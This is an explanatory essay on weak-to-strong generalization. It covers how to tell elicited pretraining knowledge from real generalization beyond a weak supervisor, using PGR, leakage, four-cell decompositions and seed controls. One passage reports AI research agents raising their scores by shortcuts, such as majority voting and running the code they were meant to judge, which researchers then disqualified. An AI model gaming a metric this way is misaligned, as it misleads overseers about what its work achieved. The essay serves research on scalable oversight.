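# Telling Elicited Pretraining Knowledge from Generalization Beyond a Weak Supervisor

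## The weak-to-strong experiment and the gain to be explained

A capable machine learning model trained on a less capable model's answers, including the wrong ones, often becomes more accurate than the less capable model. Researchers at OpenAI described this effect in December 2023 and named it weak-to-strong generalization. They wanted a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expected to face later, when people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

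The extra accuracy needs an explanation because the student correctly answers some questions that its supervisor gets wrong. Some of those answers may have been in the student's pretraining text. Or the student may have learned a rule from the supervisor's labels that is more accurate than the labels themselves, without relying on stored answers. Both explanations fit the same test score, but they lead to different expectations about supervising a model on questions that no human can answer.

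### Pretraining, fine-tuning and labels

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights to make each prediction a little better. Nobody marks which statements about chemistry are true, but the model still learns a fair amount of chemistry because representing some chemistry helps it predict the next word of a chemistry textbook. Developers call the resulting model a base model.

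Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples of one task. Each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the model is trained to give. The label for a film review might be "favourable", and the label for a science question with a proposed answer might be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Correct labels are called ground truth. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing the model's answers with the ground truth on a test set, a group of examples not used in fine-tuning.

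If a model does well on a test set, it cannot have learned those particular answers during fine-tuning, but it could have learned them during pretraining, from text that few people outside the developer can inspect.

Fine-tuning can also either elicit a capability that the model already has or teach it one that it lacked. For example, a base model that has learned a lot of chemistry may respond to an exam question with another exam question, because exam papers list one question after another. Training on a modest number of labelled examples gets the model to answer instead, without adding any chemistry. This is elicitation, which can also be done by prompting. Elicitation and teaching look alike from the outside because in both cases accuracy is low before training and higher afterwards.

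### Three training runs and one ratio

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used language models as both the weak supervisor and the strong student. They did three fine-tuning runs for each task.

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on fresh examples became the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on the weak labels, errors and all. This is the strong student.
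3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, which they gloss as "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

For the language tasks, each training set was split in two. The supervisor trained on the first half and then labelled the second. Examples that shared a question stayed in the same half, so the supervisor never labelled a question it had trained on. Its labels were probabilities, so a label of 0.95 pushed the student towards "yes" more strongly than a label of 0.55.

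All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, with pretraining compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. They shared a pretraining dataset, so whatever the student had that the supervisor lacked probably came from the student's size and amount of training rather than from documents only the student had access to.

To put results from different tasks on one scale, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

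$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.5. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative score, one that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well with weak labels as with correct ones scores 1.

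PGR doesn't show how large the gap between supervisor and ceiling is. With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 61% and a ceiling at 62%, PGR is 0.5 again, although the student gained only one percentage point. When supervisor and ceiling are equally good, PGR is undefined. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, had to set aside four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect.

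A PGR above zero is surprising, because fine-tuning rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data, simply fitting the labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. A positive PGR therefore means that the student has not copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. A short training run on limited data makes this possible, but what the student draws on in place of the labels still has to be explained.

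### What OpenAI found in 2023

The largest set of tasks was 22 public datasets that test language models on ethics, common sense, sentiment, logical inference and similar subjects. Burns and colleagues turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions and balanced the two answers, so that guessing would score 50%. Students almost always beat their supervisors. Even when the supervisor was very weak and the student was trained with many orders of magnitude more compute, plain fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap, and for the largest students PGR was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor and the size of the student.

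A change to the training objective then made a large difference. Plain fine-tuning minimizes the distance between the student's prediction and the supervisor's label. The new objective, an auxiliary confidence loss, adds a second target, which is the student's own current prediction rounded to a flat yes or no:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ the weak label, $\hat f$ the rounded prediction, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit a target. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 over the first fifth of training. For the largest students it reaches 0.75, which puts three quarters of the weight on the student's own answer and one quarter on the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the new loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly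 80%. With smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The jump to 80% does not prove that the student already had the answers, even though the method works by giving less weight to the supervisor's labels and more to the student's own predictions. The loss is closely related to self-training, an older technique in which a model trains on its own confident predictions, and theoretical work that Burns and colleagues cite found that self-training can reduce a supervisor's bias. The method also used a little outside information. It set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which makes sense only if one knows that the two answers are equally common. This mattered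 little for most datasets but improved the result significantly in a few settings.

In the chess task, the model received the moves of a game up to a puzzle position and had to produce the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the pattern on the language tasks. It helped to go up in several small steps, with a small model labelling puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled fresh puzzles for the next.

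The worst results came from reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train assistants such as ChatGPT. On OpenAI's preference data, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when the gap was small. An extra round of training on the text of the conversations and replies, with the human preferences removed, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20%, measured against a ceiling that had gone through the same extra round. Burns and colleagues add that some of those replies came from people or from stronger models, so the student may have learned from them what good replies look like.

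These figures describe models that are now several generations old. The researchers also checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, though they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process. The basic effect has held up elsewhere. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion weights, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion, and found gains on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21. This is weak statistical evidence, but the OpenAI results would not predict much benefit at this modest difference in size.

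### The leakage problem

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their set-up might make the method look better than it is. The first is that future models may copy human mistakes more easily than today's students copy a smaller model's. The second, which they call pretraining leakage, is that the pretraining text contains many examples of people doing the tasks in the experiment, such as forum questions with answers, worked exercises, and reviews next to star ratings. These examples may make the student's capabilities artificially easy to bring out.

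Their example is SciQ, one of the 22 datasets, and the way it was built shows how leakage works. *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017) describes how paid workers wrote its 13,679 questions from 28 freely licensed science textbooks, taken from online providers such as CK-12 and OpenStax. Workers chose a paragraph and wrote a question with a short answer that was clear from that paragraph. One question asks what type of organism people commonly use to make foods such as cheese and yogurt. The answer is mesophilic organisms, which grow best at moderate temperatures, and the source paragraph states that they are used to make cheese, yogurt, beer and wine.

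Now suppose a weak supervisor marks "protozoa" as correct. A student that saw the textbook paragraph in pretraining, or any of the many web pages that repeat the same fact, only needs to learn from the weak labels that 1 goes with true answers and 0 with false ones. Labels that are right 60 or 70% of the time are enough for that. The student can then mark the yogurt question correctly even though the supervisor got it wrong, and this counts in full as a gain over the supervisor in the PGR calculation.

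Leakage includes more than copied test questions. Burns and colleagues say that simple science questions similar to those in SciQ are very likely in the pretraining data "at least implicitly in some form", though they do not claim that their models trained on SciQ itself. Finding no exact copies would therefore not rule out leakage.

PGR varied across the three settings in the order that leakage would produce. It was highest on the public language tasks, for which the web is full of human answers. It was lower on chess, where the pretraining data included games between players rated at least 1800 (strong amateurs and better) but recorded the moves they played rather than the best moves. It was lowest on preference data that OpenAI had never published. But three settings are very few, and they differ in many other ways. For example, a chess model has to produce a move from dozens of possibilities,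 and people disagree about which chatbot reply is better. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling among the things they could not explain. They tried once to remove the leakage, using image models whose pretraining had included no class labels, and the student still beat its supervisor.

### Why the ratio cannot settle it

PGR is calculated from three accuracies, so it doesn't show how a student arrived at its answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 0.5 regardless of how the student gained its ten points. One student may have gained them on questions that a textbook in its pretraining data answers. Another may have trained on no relevant text, but on labels whose errors were random, so that the simplest rule that fit them was more accurate than the labels themselves.

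Dividing by the ceiling's gain over the supervisor does not correct for the leak, because the ceiling comes from the same pretrained model and benefits from the same text. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and leaked material raises the ceiling from 80% to 90% and the student from 70% to 75%. PGR is still 0.5 (15/30), even though a third of the student's gain over its supervisor now comes from leaked answers. If the leak had raised the student to 80% instead, PGR would have risen to 0.67, and a reader would credit the training method with the improvement.

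A 2026 experiment shows that a high score can fail to reflect what it is supposed to measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for weak-to-strong methods that raised PGR. On a dataset of chat preferences, two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. On mathematics and coding, though, agents got some of their high scores without using the weak supervisor or anything latent in the student. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, describes one agent that found the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right and had the student choose it. Another agent ran the code it was supposed to judge to see whether it worked.

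The researchers could catch and disqualify these entries because they looked at the methods as well as the scores. The usual safeguard, testing on data from a different source or a harder level than the training data, would not have been enough, since Wen and colleagues report that methods exploiting such patterns also did well on that data. A legitimate method, one of the agents' best, gave an improvement within the margin of noise when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. They suspect they failed to elicit the larger model's preferences properly, and they note that the agents' methods tend to exploit structure specific to the models and datasets they are given.

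The source of a student's correct answers matters because the experiment was meant as a rehearsal for tasks beyond human ability, such as judging whether a million lines of intricate code are safe to run. A user may not care whether a correct answer to a science question came from a textbook or a clever inference, but no textbook or forum holds the answers to these harder tasks. Leaked human answers would contribute nothing there, and a method that owed its PGR of 0.8 to them could fail. The failure would be hard to detect, because without correct labels there is no ceiling model to train and no PGR to compute. EleutherAI makes the related point that even a model that generalizes as intended needs checking against something more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

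Elicitation is what OpenAI hoped for from the start, not a defect. OpenAI argued that strong models do not need to learn new tasks from scratch and that "we just need to elicit their latent knowledge", meaning information that a model represents internally but does not state by default. A future system might have such knowledge about its own code even if no human had ever written it down. But knowledge that a model has absorbed from thousands of human examples may be much easier to elicit than knowledge it has only in this latent form. Burns and colleagues expected this and said that it could make their results too optimistic. A gain that needed no prior knowledge of the task would need a different interpretation, since it would depend more on the pattern of the supervisor's errors than on what the student had absorbed.

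Theorists were still working on the source of the gain in 2026. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) model the training as eliciting features already learned in pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call pretraining the essential prerequisite in language models, but they acknowledge other theoretical work in which students with no pretraining outperform their supervisors.

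## Possible sources of the gain and how to divide it among them

When training on weak labels makes a student more accurate, the improvement can come from at least five sources. The student may have memorized the test questions. It may have been exposed to reworded versions of them, or to many other questions of the same type. It may represent the relevant concept internally without stating it. The supervisor's mistakes may have cancelled out in training. Or the supervisor may have passed on something the student would have got wrong even after training on correct labels.

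Gains from memorization, paraphrases and unstated concepts all depend on what the student absorbed in pretraining, while gains from cancelled mistakes don't, at least in principle. Whatever the supervisor passes on comes from its own pretraining and fine-tuning. Any of these sources could produce the same PGR, so an evaluator has to ask what else would be true if each explanation held.

### What each explanation predicts

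If the student memorized a test question, the weak labels only have to show it the answer format. Rewording the question or replacing it with a new one of equal difficulty should then shrink the gain.

Training on paraphrased test questions produces a different pattern of gains. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that it raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning over short stories, by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. Training on a realistic number of paraphrased questions also raised scores on held-out questions from the same benchmark, so a gain on new questions may not extend beyond that benchmark. A control benchmark can also fail to reveal contamination, because the gain on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, carried over to HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. Gains from exposure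 to a type of task, such as film reviews printed next to star ratings, should carry over further still and disappear only on tasks with unfamiliar rules.

There is good evidence that models have concepts they don't state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book or which company made a given product. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and trained a simple classifier, on other questions, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a proposed answer was right. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. If a weak-to-strong gain comes from this kind of knowledge, such a classifier should work on the student before any weak supervision.

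Averaging out a supervisor's errors can produce a gain even when the model has no stored answers. *Transcendence* (2024) reports chess models that played better than the people whose games they were trained on, because the models averaged out those players' mistakes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that averaging requires uncorrelated errors. The gain should therefore shrink when the supervisor repeats the same kind of mistake.

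Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed the remaining explanation, complementary knowledge, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Complementary knowledge is what the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong even after training on correct labels. A small model can be right where a much larger one is wrong, and a student that learned those answers while keeping its own strengths would do better than either model alone.

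| Source of the gain | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The student memorized the test item | The gain shrinks when someone rewords the questions | The gain is as large on questions written after pretraining ended |
| The student saw a paraphrase or the task type | The gain reaches new items from the same benchmark but not a control benchmark for the same skill | The gain is as large on a task with invented rules |
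| The student represents the concept but never stated it | Before any weak training, a simple classifier on the student's activations separates right answers from wrong ones | The classifier does no better than guessing |
| The supervisor's errors averaged out | The gain shrinks when the errors follow a pattern that is easy to learn, and students without relevant pretraining gain too | The gain survives systematic errors but vanishes without pretraining |
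| The supervisor contributed complementary knowledge | On items that only the supervisor gets right, the student beats a fresh model trained on correct labels | The fresh model does just as well on those items |

Few of these observations are enough on their own to identify the source of the gain. A question about yeast written last week can't be in an older model's pretraining data, but its answer can be, so a new question rules out only memorization of the question itself. A classifier that succeeds on the student's activations shows that they contain the information, but not that the weak training used it.

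More than one explanation can also be true of the same item. For example, a student answering the SciQ question about the organisms that people use to make yogurt may have read three web pages on fermentation, may represent the difference between true and false statements in general, and may have trained on a supervisor whose errors on biology questions were close to random. The student might get the question wrong if any one of these were missing, in which case there is no single correct way to divide the credit among them.

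### Degrees of knowing an answer

The claim that a student "already knew" an answer suggests that it either did or didn't. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as a quantity instead. For each question they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, score them all with some method that uses the model, and count:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

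Suppose the question is the capital of France and a model scores Paris above London and Rome but below Lyon. It then knows the answer to degree 2/3. The degree also depends on the scoring method. The researchers found less knowledge when they scored answers by the model's output probabilities than when they used the classifier on its activations. The average relative gap was 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. So two students of similar size can differ a good deal in how much knowledge they have but don't express.

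Whether a model can retrieve a fact also depends on the format of the question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when facts become retrievable during a model's pretraining. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. Last, in the third stage of pretraining, it became competent at judging whether statements are true. Once a fact was retrievable in one format, it became retrievable in a second by the expected step in 32% to 72% of cases, depending on the second format.

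In weak-to-strong experiments with yes-or-no questions, a base model may complete "people make yogurt with" correctly and still fail to mark the same answer as true. Training on weak labels could teach it the answer format, and the resulting gain would look large even though it had already learned the fact in pretraining.

Training on weak labels can also change what the student represents. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit linear classifiers to the final activations of their strong models. Across a subset of the language tasks, these classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on base models and 78% on models first fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct concept easier for a linear classifier to recover. The student had part of the concept before this training, which supplied some of the rest.

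Awano and Suzuki's theory makes this division exact. In their model each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and the right answer depends on a single direction $\theta$ in that $d$-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search to a subspace of $s$ dimensions that contains $\theta$, but the student learns $\theta$ itself only from the weak labels. This takes on the order of $s^{3/2}$ training steps, each on one example. The supervisor, which also knew the subspace, needed at least on the order of $d^{p/2}s^{(p-2)/2}$ steps, where $p>2$ measures how hard the task's signal is to detect. With $d = 10{,}000$, $s = 100$ and $p = 4$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the student needs 1,000 steps and the supervisor at least ten billion. Part of the reduction comes from inputs that the student generates itself, nearly all of them inside the subspace. Awano and Suzuki call the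 result elicitation, and most of the search for $\theta$ was done in pretraining. But the student could not have answered before it had the weak labels, so the last step could strictly be called teaching.

### Sorting the test items into four cells

Goel and colleagues tried to measure how much the student and the supervisor each contributed to a real gain. Their method uses only records of which answers three models got right or wrong on the same test items, so it doesn't require access to pretraining data or model weights.

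The researchers built on EleutherAI's code for the experiment and used 15 of the language tasks from OpenAI's study. The four supervisors had between one and three billion weights (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and phi-2), and the three students had seven to nine billion (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). Running all 12 pairs on every task took 180 training runs. Each task had 5,000 test items and 10,000 training examples. The researchers split the training examples evenly between the supervisor and the student, as OpenAI had done. They trained the students with the confidence loss.

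The ceiling model differed from OpenAI's in one detail. It trained on correct labels for the same half of the data as the supervisor, so neither had seen the half that the student trained on.

Goel and colleagues then sorted the test items into four cells by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model each answered correctly, and measured the trained student's accuracy in each cell. The shares of test items in the table below follow from the average accuracies they report. For example, the supervisor gets 79.2% of items right, and 89.2% have a correct answer from the supervisor, the ceiling model or both, so the ceiling model alone gets 10% right.

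| Who answers correctly | Approximate share of test items | Trained student's accuracy | Range over the 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and ceiling model | 76% | 97% | 96.5 to 97.6% |
| Ceiling model only | 10% | 71.9% | 67.9 to 77.2% |
| Supervisor only | 3% | 42.2% | 34.9 to 50.2% |
| Neither | 11% | 12% | 10.7 to 13.8% |

Goel and colleagues interpret the 71.9% as elicitation, because the supervisor was wrong on those items and could not have supplied the answers. They interpret the 42.2% as transfer of complementary knowledge, because even the ceiling model was wrong on those items. On this reading, both sources contribute, but the student uses its existing knowledge much better than the knowledge the supervisor could add.

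Burns and colleagues did a simpler version of this in 2023. They split the items by whether the supervisor was right and measured how often the student agreed with it. Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes, and the confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on those mistakes. Goel and colleagues add the ceiling model, which separates mistakes that a well-trained student should correct from mistakes that it would probably have made itself.

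A further fact follows from how the cells are defined. Complementary knowledge can't raise the student above its supervisor on the items where it operates. On those items the supervisor scores 100% by definition, so a student at 42.2% is losing ground. All of the student's lead over the supervisor has to come from items that the supervisor got wrong. The averages give a rough account:

- about 7.2 points gained where only the ceiling model is right
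- about 1.3 points gained where neither is right
- about 1.7 points lost where only the supervisor is right
- about 2.1 points lost where both are right

The sum is 4.7 points, more than the 3.3 the researchers measured, because the cell accuracies are averages over tasks whose cells differ in size, but the proportions are still clear enough. Better transfer from the supervisor would help the student by reducing a loss of less than two points.

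### Two ceilings and two values of PGR

Complementary knowledge looks more important in Goel and colleagues' paper because they measure the gain from a different starting point. They compare the trained student with the initial student, which is the strong model before weak training, with a classifier fitted on top to read out an answer. The initial student averages 75.1%, and the supervisor scores 4.1 points higher, the trained student 7.4, and the ceiling model 11.2. Their combined ceiling, the share of items that at least one of the supervisor and the ceiling model gets right, is 14.1 points above the initial student.

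These averages are enough to work out PGR, which uses the supervisor as its starting point:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{7.4-4.1}{11.2-4.1} = \frac{3.3}{7.1} \approx 0.46$$

Against the combined ceiling it is lower:

$$\frac{7.4-4.1}{14.1-4.1} = \frac{3.3}{10.0} = 0.33$$

Both cases involve the same student and differ only in the estimate of what it could have achieved. Goel and colleagues conclude that weak-to-strong training has more room to improve than researchers had assumed.

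That conclusion depends on a student being able to reach the combined ceiling, and there is reason to doubt that it could. The student would have to pick the right model on every item where the two disagree. If a coin replaced the supervisor on yes-or-no questions, it would be right on half of the 13.7% of items that the ceiling model misses. The combined ceiling would rise to about 93%, higher than the 89.2% with a real supervisor, even though a coin has no knowledge to pass on. Abreu and colleagues make a related point about models that learn from several experts. When each of two experts is better on some inputs, a model can beat both only if the better expert tends to supply the data for each input. In the weak-to-strong set-up, the supervisor labels everything, including the items it gets wrong, so the student has little besides its own confidence for deciding which labels to trust.

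The confidence loss favours the student's own predictions, so it should raise accuracy on examples that only the ceiling model gets right and lower it on those only the supervisor gets right. Plain fine-tuning might give a different balance between the two.

### Similarity as a predictor of the gain

If supervisors contribute something that students lack, the gain should be larger when the two models make different mistakes. Testing this requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on accuracy, because two very accurate models agree most of the time whether or not they have anything in common. An older measure, error consistency, subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

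$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of items if their errors were independent (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they match on 91% instead, $k$ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended $k$ to use the models' probabilities and called the result CAPA. On yes-or-no tasks the two measures are close.

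They measured CAPA between the supervisor and the initial student before weak training and compared it with the improvement afterwards. The correlation was -0.85, so less similar pairs gained more. The accuracy gap between the two models explains much of this. With the gap held constant, the correlation weakened to -0.35, still statistically significant at p < 0.01, and the variance explained fell from about 72% to about 12% of what remained. But they also found that similarity depends mostly on the task and hardly varies between model pairs on the same task. The 180 data points therefore behave more like 15, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

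The selection of supervisors also matters, because the correlation holds among those that were at least as accurate as the initial student. The team began with more supervisors and dropped those that were less accurate than the initial student on some tasks, because they made the student worse.

Even a strong correlation would fit more than one explanation. Suppose a student has a lot of unstated knowledge about a task but answers almost at random before training. It will agree with the supervisor no more often than chance, and it has the most room to improve. Similarity would then predict the gain even though the supervisor contributed only the format. Error averaging would also fit the correlation. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) derives a gain that grows as teacher and student become less similar, and part of that gain comes from lower variance,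 without any knowledge passing from one to the other.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why a count of errors can't be the whole story. They study students simple enough for exact mathematics, in which each student can represent some patterns and not others. In the basic case, with squared error, the student's gain over its supervisor is

$$G = \lVert e_{\text{filtered}} \rVert^2 - A$$

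where $e_{\text{filtered}}$ is the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent and so doesn't inherit, and $A$ is the error that the student would make even with correct labels. In one of their examples the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, and the errors have the same overall structure in both. The student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending only on whether it can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error. They also prove that predictions on unlabelled data can't in general reveal which world one is in. Some correct labels are necessary, as they are for the four-cell split.

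### What else can fill the cells

Goel and colleagues' reading of the four cells depends on two inferences that don't follow. They infer that the student's correct answer must come from its latent knowledge when the ceiling model is right and the supervisor is wrong, and that it must come from the supervisor when the supervisor is right and the ceiling model is wrong.

The ceiling model may have learned something from the roughly 5,000 correct labels it trained on. The student could learn the same thing indirectly, because the supervisor trained on the same examples and its labels reflect them. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" whenever a sentence contains the made-up word "blicket", and a supervisor labels sentences by this rule with 30% of its answers flipped at random. No student can know the rule from pretraining, but a competent one will learn it from the noisy labels, because no other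 rule fits them as well. It will then answer correctly on test items where the supervisor is wrong. A ceiling model will also learn the rule, so all of the student's corrections will fall in the cell where only the ceiling model is right. The method would then estimate elicitation at close to 100%, although the student had no pretrained knowledge of the rule to elicit.

The error patterns of real supervisors could produce the same result. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) models a supervisor that can use only easy patterns and a student that can also use hard ones. Some training examples contain both. The supervisor labels these correctly using the easy pattern, and the student learns the hard pattern from them. The student then succeeds on test items that contain only the hard pattern, where the supervisor fails. These items are again counted in the "elicitation"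 cell, although in this account the student learned the hard pattern from the weak labels.

The 71.9% measures how often the student recovers what correct labels would have given it. Latent knowledge, averaging and generalization from easy patterns to hard ones may each account for part of that figure. Given the likely leakage, pretraining probably accounts for a large part on these 15 tasks, but the cell alone doesn't show this.

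Chance is the main difficulty with the 42.2%. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and runs with different random seeds reach nearly the same accuracy but disagree on individual items. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that two copies of the language model BERT-Base fine-tuned with different seeds gave different answers on about 8% of items, though their accuracies differed by only 0.1%. The larger BERT-Large looked worse than BERT-Base on 4.5% of items in a naive comparison, but the researchers could confirm this for only about 1.2% after controlling for chance. They also found more mislabelled and disputed items than usual among those that a much smaller BERT model reliably got right and BERT-Large reliably got wrong, so some of BERT-Large's apparent failures were errors in the test.

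The cell where only the supervisor is right contains about 3% of the test items, which is small compared with the roughly 11% of predictions that change when the model is fine-tuned on a different random half of the correct labels. Goel and colleagues report this variation and use it to explain the student's 12% accuracy on items that both other models get wrong. They take the 42.2% to be well above that level and so mostly real.

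But 12% is probably too low a noise level for this cell. Items that both models miss tend to be hard or mislabelled, and a new run will usually miss them again. Items that the small supervisor gets right are easier on average, and the ceiling model may have missed many of them by bad luck. As a rough estimate, if 11% of predictions change between two equally accurate runs, half of the changes turn a wrong answer into a right one. That is 5.5% of all items, or about 40% of the 13.7% that the ceiling model gets wrong. The 11% may not apply evenly to the strong models, so the true share could be well below 40%.

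Direct measurements exist for an older model. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks and reported how often pairs of runs were both right. Four of the tasks are also in Goel and colleagues' set and have ordinary accuracy scores. For these, the published averages imply that one run corrects 17% of another's errors on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), about a quarter on SST-2 (film review sentiment), a third on WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) and 57% on MultiRC (reading comprehension), where accuracy varied a lot between runs. No supervisor was involved. A newer and larger model may vary less between runs, but these figures cover all errors, and the rate should be higher on the easier ones.

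The results for individual pairs are mixed. If complementary knowledge came from differences in pretraining, there should be more of it when the supervisor and student belong to different model families. Except with phi-2, the supervisor's family makes almost no difference. Gemma 2 9B scores 45.2% in this cell with a Gemma supervisor, 47.1% with Qwen and 46.2% with Llama. With phi-2 it scores 50.2%. The other two students also do best with phi-2, by between 2.5 and 7 points, so students do seem to pick up something specific to it.

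The training examples provide better evidence that the supervisor influences the student. Goel and colleagues made the same four-way split for the half of the data that the student trained on using the supervisor's labels. Where only the supervisor was right, the student was correct 59% of the time, compared with 42.2% on the test set. Some of that increase comes from the student reproducing labels it was shown. Where only the ceiling model was right, the student still answered correctly 56% of the time, even after three passes through the supervisor's wrong labels.

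### A second ceiling run as a control

The effect of chance is fairly cheap to measure. It takes one more training run per student and task.

1. Train the first ceiling model on correct labels and use it, together with the supervisor, to sort the test items into the four cells.
2. Train a second ceiling model with a different seed. It should use the same inputs as the student, with correct labels in place of the supervisor's, so that the labels and the seed are the only differences.
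3. Measure the student and the second ceiling model in each cell, without re-sorting the items.

The second ceiling model has never seen the supervisor's labels, so whatever it gets right in the cell where only the supervisor was right is due to chance or to the different half of the training data. If it scores 12% there and the student scores 42%, about 30 points need another explanation, most naturally complementary knowledge. If it scores 38% instead, only 4 points do. Goel and colleagues have already done most of the work, since they fine-tuned models on correct labels for the second half to get their 11%. This control needs the same comparison for each cell.

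A second run of the ceiling model also corrects the estimate of the student's shortfall in the cell where only the ceiling model was right. The first ceiling model scores 100% there by construction, 28 points above the student's 71.9%. That gap overstates the shortfall because the first model got some of those items right by chance, and a second run would miss a portion of them. If the second run scored 85%, the student's real shortfall would be 13 points.

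One extra run gives a usable estimate when the test set has thousands of items, but not for a cell that holds 3% of a small test set. Zhong and colleagues pretrained each model ten times, fine-tuned each copy five times, and scored each item by the share of runs that got it right. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they mixed small and large models into two equivalent groups and compared the groups. Few laboratories can repeat the pretraining, but five fine-tuning seeds per model are feasible at the sizes in these experiments. With those seeds, an evaluator could restrict the cells to items that the ceiling model consistently gets right or consistently gets wrong.

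Training ceiling models with more seeds won't separate latent knowledge from what was learned from the labels, because every ceiling model trains on the same kind of labels. In the "blicket" example, a second ceiling run would agree with the first almost perfectly, and the student's corrections would still count as elicitation. Measuring how much the student already knew requires testing what it can do without the supervisor's labels.

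## Baselines that leave the supervisor out

If a student can do a task without the weak supervisor's labels, those labels did not give it the ability. An evaluator can test whether the student already has the ability by prompting it before any weak training, fitting a simple classifier to its activations, training it on labels it generates itself, or sampling many answers to each question. Each method can overstate or understate what the student could already do.

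### Prompting

A zero-shot prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, and ends where the word "yes" or "no" would come next. The evaluator counts whichever word the model gives the higher probability as the model's answer. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples before the question. Neither method changes the model's weights.

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven of their language tasks, using correct labels for the examples. Prompting did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply at the largest, where prompting with five solved examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Five labels can't teach a model much science, so most of what the ceiling model could do on those tasks must have been available before fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues also tried prompts with examples labeled by the weak supervisor. For the largest students,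 this worked at least as well as plain fine-tuning on weak labels, though the confidence loss usually beat both.

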